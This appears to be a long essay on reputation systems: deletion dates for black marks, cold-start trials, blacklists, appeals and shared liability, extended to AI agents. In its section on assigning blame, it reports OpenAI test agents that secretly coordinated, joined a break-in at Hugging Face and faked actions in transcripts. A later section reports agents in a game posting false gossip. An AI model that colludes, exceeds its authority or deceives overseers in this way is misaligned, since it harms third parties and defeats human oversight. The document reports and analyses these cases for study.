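Basing a deletion date on risk does not establish whether people do better once the record is gone. J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr examined this question with Michigan data in *Expungement of Criminal Convictions* (2020). Under the law they studied, people with few convictions could ask a judge to set one aside after waiting at least five years. The public could then no longer see the record, but the police kept a copy.

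Within five years of having a conviction set aside, 7.1% of people were arrested again and 4.2% were convicted again. After one year, their wages were about 22% higher than expected from their earlier trend, mostly because people without work found jobs and people with little work found more.

These people were far from typical, however. Only 6.5% of those who qualified had a conviction set aside within five years of becoming eligible. They had already stayed out of trouble for years, made the effort to apply, and convinced a judge. The low rate of new convictions shows that this process chose safe people, but not that clearing everyone's record would be equally safe. The estimated wage gain may also be too high, because people who are about to look for a better job have a good reason to apply, and their wages might have risen anyway.

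Michigan began clearing many convictions automatically in April 2023, generally seven years after a misdemeanour and ten years after a felony. Because people no longer have to apply, researchers can compare those who have just reached the seven- or ten-year mark with similar people who are still waiting. That would give a better estimate of the gains from clearing records, but still not of how many crimes the longer-lasting records had deterred.

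### How to set a deletion date

A marketplace can adapt Blumstein and Nakamura's method to its own black marks:

1. Group marked traders by the seriousness of the betrayal, and measure how often they betray someone after one clean year, two clean years and so on.
2. Compare them with unmarked traders who handle similar deals, and decide how much extra risk is acceptable. The first year in which the difference is small enough is the earliest deletion date that the evidence supports.
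3. Calculate the largest temptation that a mark of this length would deter.
4. If that is too small, compare the harm from extra betrayals with the harm of excluding people for longer.

A trader whom everybody refuses has no chance to cheat, so the marketplace learns almost nothing from her clean record while she is excluded. To learn more, it has to let some marked traders make small deals, or use evidence of how they behaved elsewhere. It also needs to keep sealed copies of deleted marks to check whether its estimate is still right.

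Suppose the evidence points to eight years, traders make one deal a year, and s is 0.9. If everyone refuses marked traders, the suspension formula gives a ceiling of 5.1, which is enough if the usual temptation is 4. If the usual temptation is 6, the mark would have to last 11 years, and for the last three it would exclude people whose risk is already acceptable. The marketplace could instead delete the mark after eight years and take a bond of about 0.9 from every trader. The bond would make up the difference if the marketplace caught every betrayal.

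The bond has another advantage over the extra three years of exclusion, which deter betrayal only if the marketplace itself enforces them. After the eighth year, a truster who sees the mark has no reason of his own to refuse a profitable deal.

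## Admitting newcomers without a record

Once a marketplace deletes a trader's only black mark, her record is as empty as a newcomer's, so a truster has to judge both by what he knows about newcomers in general. If too many newcomers cheat, he will refuse them all, and a reliable one can't get the first deal that would show she is reliable. Designers of rating systems call this the cold-start problem.

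Suppose 40% of new sellers are reliable and the rest cheat their first customer. If a customer gains $100 from an honest deal and loses $100 from a dishonest one, he loses $20 on average by trying a new seller. But a reliable seller with a 90% chance of staying in the market after each deal will make nine more deals on average, which are worth $900 to her later customers. Since only 40% of new sellers are reliable, trying one is worth an average of $360 to later customers. Each customer would still rather let somebody else go first and then read the rating for free.

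The seller could offer her first customer a $20 discount to cover his expected loss. But some newcomers can't afford to, a minimum wage can stop workers from charging less, and buyers may take a very low price as a sign of poor quality. The discount also won't deter a cheat who expects to make more than $20 from the deal.

### Paying for a first trial

In *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets* (2014), Amanda Pallais tested whether trials are worth their cost. She used oDesk, a website where employers hired freelancers for online work and rated them publicly. She advertised data-entry jobs of about ten hours, and 3,767 people who charged $3 an hour or less applied. She hired 952 of them at random and compared their later careers with those of the other applicants. Some of those she hired received a brief public rating, and others received a more detailed one that included information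 such as their speed and accuracy.

Over the next two months, getting one of these jobs roughly tripled the earnings of people who had never worked on the site before. The increase was small in dollars because many beginners found no work. Some of the increase could have come from practice, but workers with detailed ratings did better on average than workers who had done the same job and received brief ratings, so the information itself was valuable.

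Each worker earned at most $30 for ten hours at $3 an hour, so the wages for all 952 came to less than $29,000, not counting the site's fees and the time spent checking the work. Pallais estimated that, under plausible assumptions, the benefits to the whole market exceeded the cost, even though some of the workers she helped may have taken jobs from others.

An ordinary employer would have paid the same cost and received little of the benefit. The website has a better reason to pay because it earns a commission on later jobs. In the new-seller example, a marketplace would break even on a $20 trial if it collected about 6% of what later customers gain. It would also need to make identities costly to replace, or people who failed the trial could come back for another.

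### Starting with small deals

A trial costs less if the first deal is small. If that deal is a tenth of the usual size, the customer's expected loss falls from $20 to $2. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Renewal* (1999) analyses partnerships in which either partner may be unreliable and the stakes grow over time. Watson shows that two trustworthy partners can reach full cooperation no matter how much they doubt each other at first, as long as the stakes start small enough.

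A cheat could respond by behaving well until the deals are large. Whether she does depends on how fast they grow. Suppose she earns *a* from an honest deal and (1 + x)*a* from betraying her customer. If the next deal would earn her *b* honestly, waiting until then to cheat is worth *a* + s(1 + x)*b*. She does better to cheat now if

b/a ≤ x/[s(1 + x)]

By this formula, a cheat with a temptation of 2 and a survival probability of 0.5 cheats at once if each deal is no more than a third larger than the last. If the first deal earns her $10 honestly and deals grow by 25%, she gets $30 by cheating now and, on average, 10 + 0.5 × 37.50 = $28.75 by waiting for the second. If deals double instead, waiting for the second gets her $40 on average. If the largest deal allowed is $100, she then waits until she reaches an $80 deal. Growth must be slower for a more patient cheat to cheat at once. At a survival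 probability of 0.6, the limit is 11% per deal. A reliable seller with a survival probability of 0.9 has no reason to cheat at any stage.

A slow schedule is hard to keep to. Once the cheats have betrayed someone over $10, the remaining sellers are all reliable, and customers will want to move straight to $100 deals. But if cheats expect this, they will behave well on the first deal, because waiting is now worth 10 + 0.5 × 300 = $160. The marketplace therefore needs a cap that a buyer and seller can't agree to ignore.

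In Watson's model, the same two partners stay together, so a partner who risks an early loss also receives the later gains. Among strangers, a new seller's first customer still expects to lose $2 for the benefit of others. Starting with a small deal reduces that loss, but someone still has to bear it. Reliable newcomers also lose money while they are limited to small deals, which is why Friedman and Resnick considered probation wasteful.

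### Judging people by their group

A truster who can't see someone's record may judge her by a group she belongs to. Economists call this statistical discrimination. Suppose an employer will accept up to a 20% chance that an applicant has a conviction, and that 10% of one group and 25% of another have one. If he can see records, he can hire people from both groups who have no conviction. If he can't, he may reject everyone in the second group, although three quarters of them have no conviction.

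Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr studied this problem in *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018). "Ban the box" laws stop employers from asking about convictions on application forms. Supporters hoped the laws would reduce unemployment among black men, who are more likely than white men to have a conviction. Agan and Starr sent about 15,000 online applications from invented young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after such laws took effect. The applicants had either typically black or typically white names, and some had a felony conviction.

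Employers who asked about convictions were 63% more likely to call back applicants without a conviction than applicants with one. Before the laws made these employers remove the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants. Afterward, they received 43% more. Agan and Starr think employers were acting on an exaggerated idea of how much conviction rates differ by race. Employers who reject most of a group also have little chance to learn that they are wrong about it.

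Maurice Emsellem and Beth Avery of the National Employment Law Project, a group that campaigns for workers, replied to an early version of the study in 2016. They argued that the problem was employers' racial discrimination, and called for enforcing the laws against it rather than bringing back the question. The study measured callbacks, not hires, so it can't show how many people with convictions were hired because of laws removing the question.

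The effect of ban-the-box laws on who got jobs is unsettled. *The Unintended Consequences of "Ban the Box"* (2020), by Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen, found that the laws reduced employment among young black men without a college degree by 3.4 percentage points. Anne Burton and David Wasser later corrected errors in the list of laws behind that estimate and found a similar effect in one national survey but no clear effect in a larger one. Terry-Ann Craigie found that the laws increased public-sector employment among people with convictions by about 30%, and found no evidence of discrimination against young minority men. Agan and Starr's experiment is still good evidence that employers called back relatively fewer black applicants.

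### Which agents firms let in

An AI agent that visits a shop for the first time is also a newcomer, and some firms have decided to refuse almost all such agents. United (2026) announced on 11 November that it would block unauthorised third-party agents on its own site and through travel agencies. The airline warned that agents may make unintended purchases, change accounts or spend frequent-flyer miles, but cited no incidents. It also pointed out that a human must confirm at check-in that bags contain no explosives.

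Colhoun reports in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* that United has banned AI agents from making bookings without its permission, but that travellers can still use AI to compare its fares. United has reserved the right to cancel bookings that break the ban. Travel agencies can ask for permission to use their own AI tools, but United had no such agreements when it announced the ban.

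Bishop (2026) reported in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon blocked Meta's agent Muse in September over security, privacy and transparency. Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site* quotes an Amazon spokesperson as saying that shopping apps should "operate openly" and respect a business's decision not to take part. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself while browsing, and was also worried about access to customers' information, though Meta says Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. In October, JPMorgan Chase barred outside agents from acting in customers' accounts, according to PYMNTS's *United Blocks AI Agents as Airbnb and OpenAI Build Their Own*.

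Delta is more open to agents. Biometric Update's *Indicio*, an article about a webinar by the identity software vendor Indicio, reports that Delta lets agents book through customers' own accounts and holds the customers responsible for overseeing them. Small (2026), in *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights*, also reports that Delta and American have signalled that agents can book in some circumstances.

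Shaikh's *Ed Bastian Says Delta Will Take ‘Nuanced’ Approach to AI Agents* summarises a Bloomberg interview in which Bastian, Delta's chief executive, described a more cautious policy. He said Delta can recognise agents and will answer those looking for fares. Using the interviewer as an example, he said, "We understand who Lisa is, not who Lisa's agent is." Delta would therefore allow only actions it knows Lisa wants, such as checking in.

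An agent that uses Lisa's account borrows her record. Delta may have dealt with her for years, and she has miles and good standing to lose. Making her responsible for the agent also gives her a reason to choose it carefully. But Delta can't tell from the login alone whether the agent is acting for Lisa, for her husband or for someone who stole her password.

### What a blanket ban costs

A blanket ban is group screening, because it treats each agent as a risk without looking at how it behaves. It can stop fraud and costly mistakes even if the firm cannot tell good agents from bad ones. It also turns away honest customers who use agents, but the firm loses little if most of them then book for themselves.

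Suppose an airline earns $20 from an honest booking and loses $500 on a harmful one. If it blocks agents, 90% of honest customers book by hand instead, so each honest booking blocked costs it only $2 on average. The airline could instead screen agents for 10 cents per booking, which would catch 90% of harmful bookings but also block 5% of honest ones. The table uses these invented figures to show how much better or worse off the airline would be than under a ban, per 1,000 bookings that agents attempt.

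| Harmful bookings | Admit every agent | Screen agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $1,500 better | $1,750 better |
| 0.5% | $510 worse | $1,540 better |
| 2% | $8,040 worse | $760 better |
| 5% | $23,100 worse | $800 worse |

If more than 0.4% of bookings are harmful, the airline does better to ban agents than to admit them all. At that threshold, a ban blocks about 250 honest bookings for every harmful one. Screening does better than a ban over a much wider range of harmful-booking rates, but the table excludes its setup cost. If that cost is $1 million a year and 2% of bookings are harmful, the airline needs about 1.3 million agent bookings a year to justify screening.

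Few firms get close to that many. Uber handled 320 million trips and deliveries in the week of Halloween 2026, and agents ordered 500 of the meals and four of the rides, according to Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights*. An airline with the same number of agent bookings would gain only about $20,000 a year from screening. Bastian also called the number of agents visiting Delta modest.

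Screening becomes more worthwhile as customers depend more on agents. If half of them would go elsewhere when an airline blocked their agent, the airline would need only about 120,000 agent bookings a year to cover the $1 million. Firms can share the cost of checking agents through Visa's and Mastercard's schemes, though Birch points out that registration with a card network doesn't by itself prove who an agent works for or what that person has authorised. A merchant with better evidence of both would let through fewer harmful bookings.

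A ban also produces no record of which agents would have behaved well, and a developer who makes a safer agent gets no more business from that firm. The ban may even reward agents for hiding what they are. If the firm blocks every agent that identifies itself but detects only some of those that don't, the only agents that get through will be ones that didn't identify themselves.

Better screening might not end the bans, because firms have other reasons for them that apply even to honest agents. Engadget quotes United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, as saying he doesn't want to create "another middleman" between the airline and its customers. In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt says that airlines pay for flight searches and that United probably wants to avoid the cost of a surge of automated ones.

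### Giving new agents limited authority

A firm can also admit unknown agents but limit what they can do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, calls this "graduated authority". An agent that has earned little trust works under mandatory oversight and a cap on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation can work with little intervention.

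Tomašev and colleagues distinguish reputation, which is an agent's public history, from trust, which depends on the customer and the task. A good reputation for booking restaurants may not be enough for someone who wants an agent to move his savings. They would also vary an agent's permissions with the task:

- For routine tasks that are easy to undo, an agent can have standing permission. It might qualify through a reputation score, membership of an organisation or a safety certificate, so even an agent without a record could get some work.
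- For tasks with higher stakes, it gets permission only for as long as the task lasts, and may also need a person's approval.
- If it passes part of a job to another agent, it can pass on only the permissions needed for that part.
- If its reputation drops suddenly, the system cancels its permissions at once, including any that it has passed on.

A mistake by Muse shows why it matters whether a task can be undone. Meta employees testing the agent complained that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission, according to internal messages that Reuters obtained and Biometric Update describes. Meta called this and other problems isolated incidents. Under graduated authority, Muse might have been allowed to book a refundable room on its own but would have needed approval for a non-refundable one.

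A value cap limits the loss whatever the cause. The threat of a bad record may deter a dishonest principal, but it can't stop an honest agent from misunderstanding a request or falling for a stranger's trick. But the merchant needs a way to check the cap. Biometric Update reports that the World Bank recommends recording whom an agent acts for, what it may do, within what limits and until when.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a framework but doesn't test it, so it offers no evidence on how large the caps should be or how fast they should rise. Tomašev and colleagues recognise that an agent could build its reputation by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks. They suggest replacing the single score with signed credentials for particular skills, but customers would then have to decide whose signatures to trust.

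The formula for rising stakes also suggests that the marketplace should raise an agent's cap in small steps and count only deals close to the current cap toward each increase. If a hundred small purchases could raise the cap from $5 to $500, a cheat would have a good reason to make them honestly and then cheat on a large one. The marketplace should also apply one cap to all of a principal's new agents together, because 20 agents with a $50 cap each could otherwise put $1,000 at risk at once.

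## Wrongful blacklisting, shared blame and appeals

When cheats are rare, most black marks can belong to honest traders, as an earlier example showed, and a more accurate detector may not fix this. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 traders, of whom 1% are cheats. Its detector catches 95% of cheats and wrongly flags 2% of honest traders, so q is 2% and r is 5%. It flags 95 cheats and 198 honest traders, so only about 32% of flagged traders are cheats. If the marketplace bans everyone it flags, it will ban about two honest traders for every cheat.

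It could instead require flags from two independent detectors. If the second is as accurate as the first, both will flag about 90 cheats and four honest traders, so about 96% of those it bans will be cheats. But it would miss ten cheats instead of five.

### When two flags are really one

Two detectors are independent only if honest traders flagged by the first are no more likely than other honest traders to be flagged by the second. This often isn't true, because both detectors may rely on the same false complaint or react to the same harmless oddity, such as a seller shipping from an unusual address.

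The problem is worst when blacklists copy one another. Suppose a second marketplace copies some of the first one's flags without checking them, and uses its own detector for everyone else.

| Share of flags copied | Cheats among traders with two flags |
|---|---|
| None | 96% |
| 10% | 80% |
| 50% | 48% |
| All | 32% |

For example, development banks enforce each other's debarments, so a contractor excluded by five banks may have only one finding against it. A shared list should therefore record where each flag came from, so that trusters can count findings instead of lists. Copying flags also makes mistakes harder to fix, because a trader removed from the first list may still be on the copies.

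### The Consulting Association

In February 2009, investigators from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), Britain's data protection regulator, raided Ian Kerr's offices. According to the ICO's *Construction employment deny list*, his company, the Consulting Association, kept an index of thousands of construction workers, many of them union members. The investigators seized records on 3,213 people.

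Hunton Andrews Kurth's *ICO Dawn Raid Uncovers Covert Database of Construction Workers* reports that more than 40 construction companies used the records to vet job applicants without their knowledge or consent. One entry read "ex-shop steward, definite problems" and another "Irish ex-Army, bad egg". Companies paid £3,000 a year plus £2.20 for each person's details, according to Personnel Today's *Blacklisting ban call after construction sector data protection scandal*. SHP's *Secret database held personal information on construction workers* adds that companies could also enter workers they considered troublesome. One company's grudge could therefore keep a worker from being hired by any of the others.

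Hemmings writes in *Every man a capitalist* that companies used the list to refuse people work because of their union membership, political beliefs, or health and safety activities, often on the basis of little more than "gossip". The list did not target dishonest or incompetent workers. Dave Smith, a construction worker, had a 36-page file, and he says in Hazards' *All fired up* (2009) that everything in it relates to safety. Punishing workers who point out dangers makes building sites less safe.

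Workers could suspect they were on a list but could not check. Building traces the raid to a meeting the previous July with two electricians who believed companies were blacklisting them. The ICO then raided a contractor and found documents that led it to Kerr.

The ICO ordered Kerr to stop using the system, and a court fined him £5,000, which was less than two companies' annual subscriptions. Leigh Day's *Blacklisted workers win compensation and apology from construction companies* reports that 771 workers who sued the companies won a total believed to be about £75 million, or roughly £97,000 each. Some had lost job opportunities for up to 30 years. GMB (2016), a union with 116 members among the claimants, says they also received a full apology.

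These workers got the evidence they needed from the files, but too late to save their careers. Many others may never learn whether they were listed. Hemmings writes that the investigators left most of the Consulting Association's data behind and that it was later destroyed.

A right to correct errors would have helped workers whose files contained false gossip, but not someone like Smith, who really had complained about safety. A trust rule therefore has to define what counts as a betrayal, so that people can challenge entries that are true but don't describe one. In 2010, Britain banned blacklists meant to help employers discriminate against union members.

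### Errors in credit files

Americans can see and dispute what is in their credit files, but many files still contain mistakes. Hunton's *FTC Study Reports on Inaccuracies in Consumer Credit Reports* describes a study by the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, in which 1,001 volunteers checked their reports from the three main credit bureaus with the help of a study associate. The FTC encouraged those who found potentially important errors to dispute them, then compared their credit scores before and after any corrections.

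About 26% of the volunteers found at least one error that might affect their score, and 5% had errors that could get them worse terms on loans or insurance. Disputes often worked, and according to insideARM's *Follow-Up Study on Credit Report Accuracy*, one in five volunteers had an error that a bureau corrected. But when the FTC went back to people whose disputes had not been resolved, most still believed their report was wrong.

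Some of those people may have been mistaken, since a bureau can be right to reject a dispute. But the volunteers had expert help, and people checking files alone would probably find fewer errors. The volunteers also had little reason to dispute mistakes in their favour, so the study measures false marks better than missing ones.

### How people can contest a record

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a dispute usually goes like this:

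1. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell her which bureau supplied it. She can then get a free copy.
2. If she disputes an entry, the bureau must investigate at no charge, normally within 30 days, and pass the dispute on to whoever supplied the information.
3. The bureau must correct or delete anything that it finds to be wrong or can't verify.
4. If it keeps the entry, she can add a short statement giving her side.

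This works well against a debt that nobody can document any more, but less well if a lender checks its own faulty records and confirms the mistake. She also may not learn about the error until she has been refused a loan because of it, though she can ask the bureau to send the correction to companies that recently received her report.

European data protection law gives people the right to see and correct information about themselves. If a company makes an important decision about someone entirely by computer, they can usually ask for a person to review it. In 2023, the EU's highest court ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if lenders rely on it heavily. A scoring company therefore can't always avoid responsibility by saying that the lender made the final decision.

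Only people have these rights, but the EU's Digital Services Act also gives business sellers some protection. An online marketplace that suspends a seller for breaking its rules must explain why. Unless it is small, the marketplace must also give the seller at least six months to complain, free of charge, and can't leave the decision on the complaint entirely to software. An AI agent has no such rights, so its principal has to bring the appeal.

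### When appeals strengthen a ban

Appeals free some cheats as well as honest traders. Whether this weakens deterrence depends on who appeals. Suppose every cheat appeals and 10% of them win, while 90% of the honest traders who appeal win. The table applies these assumptions to the marketplace with one detector. The last column also assumes that the same error rates apply to each deal, that one mark leads to a lifetime ban, and that s is 0.9.

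| | False-mark rate | Missed-betrayal rate | Cheats among banned traders | Largest temptation deterred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No appeals | 2% | 5% | 32% | 7.1 |
| 90% of wrongly banned traders appeal | 0.4% | 14.5% | 69% | 7.4 |
| 20% of wrongly banned traders appeal | 1.6% | 14.5% | 34% | 6.6 |

If most honest traders appeal, fewer false marks stand, so the ban deters cheating even when the temptation is slightly larger, although more cheats escape. If few honest traders appeal, the procedure mainly helps cheats. A marketplace should therefore tell traders about their marks, show them the evidence and make appeals easy and cheap.

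### Towns that answered for their merchants

An appeal can establish what happened without settling who should bear the mark. In medieval Europe, a merchant could lose his goods because somebody else from his town had not paid a debt. Greif (2002), in *Institutions and Impersonal Exchange*, calls this the "community responsibility system". Suppose a merchant from Pisa borrowed money in Florence and didn't repay it:

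1. The lender complained to a court in Florence.
2. If the court believed him, it demanded compensation from Pisa. It could also seize the goods of any Pisan merchants in Florence.
3. Pisa investigated. If it agreed that the debt was unpaid, it compensated the lender and made the borrower cover the cost.
4. If Pisa refused to pay, Florence could keep the goods, and trade between the two towns might stop for a time.

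Pisa's court had an incentive to favour Pisans, but protecting one dishonest merchant could ruin business for the rest. Suppose he owes 110, including interest, and the lender and the Florentine court together spend 15 on the case. Florence demands 125, and Pisa spends another 10 on its own investigation. If 50 Pisan merchants each earn 5 a year in Florence, protecting him would risk 250 a year, so Pisa does better to pay the 125 and charge him 135.

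The system could deter even a merchant on his last trip before retirement, who had no future trade to lose. A lender needed to know only the merchant's name and town, not his history. Merchants from the same town often travelled and lodged together and witnessed each other's contracts, so it was hard to lie about one's name or town. Lenders also had a reason to report defaults, because they could expect compensation.

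Two honest courts could still disagree. In 1238, a woman named Beatrice asked Florence to retaliate against Pisa over money she said a Pisan's heirs owed her. Florence agreed after Pisa refused to pay. Such retaliation was temporary, and trade could resume afterward even if nobody had paid in full. *The Empirical Method of Comparative and Historical Institutional Analysis*, a longer account by Greif, argues that the conflict had to be damaging enough to discourage both towns from lying about the facts.

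The rules were widespread. In Greif's account, 33 of the 44 surviving Florentine commercial treaties up to 1300 mention the system. In England, Leeds and several other towns required a defaulter to compensate any neighbour whose goods had been seized because of him, or face expulsion. The system could threaten people who had nothing to do with trade, and university students in Bologna asked for immunity from it as early as 1155.

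It is less clear how far the system replaced public courts. Greif cites the Champagne fairs, whose officials could exclude a defaulter's compatriots if his home town didn't make him pay. But the fairs had public courts, and Edwards and Ogilvie (2012) show that merchants could appeal from them to higher courts. In 1287, for example, several townspeople from Châlons-sur-Marne appealed to Paris over a seizure of cloth. Shared liability at the fairs may therefore have been a tool that public courts used rather than a substitute for them.

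### Why the system declined

Greif argues that the growth of trade undermined the system. As towns grew, people knew fewer of their neighbours and could more easily lie about where they came from. In 1275, a court at the English fair of St Ives held merchants from Leicester liable for the debt of Thomas Coventry. The merchants swore that he had never been one of them. Coventry then turned up at the fair, admitted that he was from Leicester, and sued the people who had accused him of not paying.

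Rich merchants also turned against the system. They could borrow on their own reputations, so they gained little from their town's guarantee, and they had the most goods abroad for foreign courts to seize. In 1279, Florence, Venice, Genoa and many other Italian cities agreed to abolish the system.

England abolished group liability for debts in 1275, before it had a good replacement. According to a law passed eight years later, merchants who had lent money were becoming poorer because they had no quick way to recover it. The old system didn't disappear at once. About a third of the London mayor's surviving letters on economic matters from 1360 to 1370 still referred to it. In the model in *On the Evolution of Collective Enforcement Institutions* (Masten and Prüfer, 2014), the existence of courts weakens enforcement by communities. A marketplace that wants to replace group liability with individual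 liability should therefore first make sure it can identify individuals and collect from them.

### Which part of an AI system to blame

An AI agent is a running copy of a model. A developer trained the model and a principal put the agent to work, so a black mark could go to the agent, the model, the developer or the principal. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the AI hosting company Hugging Face, and the results of a black mark in that case could be very different depending on which of the four received it.

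Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills. The agents were supposed to work alone, but about 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of these took part in the attack. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and the other 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

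| Who gets the mark | Number of marks | Who would face exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Running copy | About 700 | Copies that have mostly stopped running |
| Model | 2 | All copies of the research model and of GPT-5.6 Sol, whoever uses them |
| Developer | 1 | All agents built on OpenAI's models |
| Principal | 1 | All agents that OpenAI runs for itself |

OpenAI was both the developer and the principal here. If a shop had run the agents, the last two marks would have gone to different companies.

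Blacklisting only the running copies that took part is fairest to the others. One agent in the incident recognised the attack as malicious and decided to stay out of it. A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* asked for that agent's name so that people could honour it. But a copy that stops when its task ends has almost no future trade to lose, so a ban can hardly deter it. Some copies agreed to risk failing their own tasks to get information for other copies.

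It is also hard to tell which copy did what. One agent accidentally posted under another's name, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had faked. Wijk and colleagues had too much material to read themselves, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models they were investigating. They found errors in its analysis and could not rule out that it had misled them. An appeal about an agent's conduct should not depend on analysis by another copy of the same model.

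Copies of a model share the same training, so what one does is evidence of what others might do. Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90% joined it. But fewer than 4% of all the agents that OpenAI launched took part, so the model's record depends heavily on which agents are counted. The 700 agents that took part are also not 700 independent pieces of evidence, because nearly all were copies of one model and they were influencing each other.

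A mark against the model can also be too broad or have no effect. OpenAI had turned off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the test, so a shop using the public version might face much less risk. OpenAI has deactivated the research model, so banning it would achieve nothing.

Only the developer can change how a model is trained, and it has a lasting business to protect, as a medieval town did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, the research organisation where Wijk and Cotra work, wants investigators to ask whether misconduct can be traced to particular training runs. If it can, the developer is the right party to blame. But banning a large developer would harm many customers who did nothing wrong. It could also make developers less willing to let outsiders investigate. Wijk and colleagues had this risk in mind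 when they edited their account.

**The principal** chooses the agent, decides what it may do and profits from its work. Credentials that name the principal also make it easier to find than a copy of the agent that has stopped running. As with Delta's customers, liability gives the principal a reason to choose carefully and set sensible limits. But a small shop can't inspect a model's training, and blaming the shop doesn't protect other shops that use the same faulty model.

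Comparing records across shops can often help a marketplace tell whether a model or a shop is at fault. Suppose 100 shops run agents on the same model. If the agents cheat in about 1% of deals at nearly every shop, the model is probably at fault. If they cheat in 10% of deals at one shop and almost never at the other 99, the marketplace should look at how that shop uses them.

The medieval towns suggest a way to compensate the victim before anyone has settled who was at fault. The marketplace could make the principal pay first, then let it recover the money from the developer if it can show that the model was at fault. In the meantime, the marketplace could limit what other copies of the model may do. Principals who use the model safely should be able to appeal against those limits with evidence from their own agents' records.

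## How language-model agents respond to reputation

A ban does little harm to a running copy that stops when its task ends, so a bad record can change how agents behave only if something connects the principal's later losses to the agent's decision.

### How a penalty can reach an agent

Suppose a shop would lose more in future orders than its agent could gain by taking a customer's money and sending nothing. There are four ways this could affect what the shop's agents do:

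- Reasoning within a task. The shop tells the agent to maximise long-term profit, and the agent works out that cheating would cost more than it gains. An agent with orders to maximise profit on this one sale would cheat.
- Memory between tasks. The agent keeps notes, reads that customers left after it cheated, and behaves differently next time.
- Later training. The developer trains the model on what happened, so future copies are less likely to cheat.
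- The principal's choice. The shop sees its sales fall and replaces the agent or changes its instructions.

Training or replacing an agent can work even if the agent never considers its reputation, but only after somebody has been cheated. Reasoning about reputation can prevent the first betrayal if the agent has a reason to care about later deals. Most of the experiments below give agents that reason by telling them to earn as much as they can in a game.

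### Gossip among strangers

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested how agents reason about a public record. Nine agents played a donation game. In each of 36 rounds, one agent could give up 1 unit to give another agent 5, or refuse. Every pair met once, so a recipient could never donate back to its donor. If everyone donated, each agent would donate four times, receive four donations and gain 16 units overall.

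Each agent was prompted to be rational and far-sighted and to care only about its own payoff. It could read notes on its own past deals. In the version with gossip, the recipient also posted a short public message about the donor, in a tone of praise, neutral comment, mockery, complaint or harsh criticism. All agents could read all earlier messages, and the prompt included a warning to donors that a message could affect how others treated them.

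Suppose agents refuse to help anyone reported for refusing. An agent that always donates pays 1 now, receives 5 the next time it is a recipient, and so on. If it gives each later round a weight of s relative to the one before, donating is worth

−1 + 5s − s² + 5s³ − … = (5s − 1)/(1 − s²)

An agent that refuses gets 0, so donating is worthwhile if s is at least 0.2. Without gossip, donating is never worthwhile because nobody else finds out. It is also never worthwhile if everyone knows which round is the last, because agents then have no reason to donate in that round, so they have none in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

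The table shows how often donors gave. The weight on the future was 0.99 except where the heading gives another value. Zhu and colleagues class the first four as reasoning models and the rest as chat models.

| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, weight of 0.1 | Gossip, known last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 1% | 2% |
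| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 52% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% | 4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 100% | 96% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 0% | 94% | 27% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 24% | 54% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 50% | 0% |

DeepSeek's thinking mode and o4-mini followed the incentives closely. With a weight of 0.5, DeepSeek estimated that cooperating was worth about 2, which matches the formula. GPT-4o mini kept donating after the incentive was gone, so gossip may have led it to cooperate without weighing the penalty.

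These are averages of only five runs, and some are imprecise; the standard error for Gemini's 60% is 22 percentage points. The prompts also included instructions for checking whether departing from the plan would benefit the agent. Without those instructions, DeepSeek's thinking mode and o4-mini donated every time, but Llama's donation rate fell from 94% to 58%. When Zhu and colleagues changed the game so that both partners chose at once, Llama cooperated only 17% of the time.

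Earlier work by Piedrahita and co-authors suggested that better reasoning makes models more selfish. Zhu and colleagues reply that it makes them more sensitive to incentives. If so, an agent that behaves well while customers can review it may cheat when it expects no review or no further deals.

### When gossip is false or unclear

Some agents posted false messages although nobody had told them to lie. Gemini once praised a donor for cooperating when the donor had given nothing, and Qwen condemned a donor that had just helped it.

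Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers that never donated, praised each other and accused everyone else. With most models, the attackers still earned less than the ordinary agents, who compared the gossip with their own experience. This comparison is easier in a small group than in a market where a buyer has never dealt with most sellers.

In another test, donors could post their own account of what they had done. In two more tests, recipients could post only a 0 or a 1, with or without an explanation that 1 was good and 0 was bad.

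| Model | Ordinary gossip | Donors also report | 0 or 1, unexplained | 0 or 1, explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, thinking mode | 100% | 100% | 82% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 94% | 20% | 99% |
| Kimi K2 | 73% | 22% | 3% | 56% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69% | 0% | 19% | 36% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 92% | 99% | 100% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, non-thinking mode | 94% | 73% | 87% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94% | 15% | 10% | 81% |
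| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 71% | 26% | 47% |

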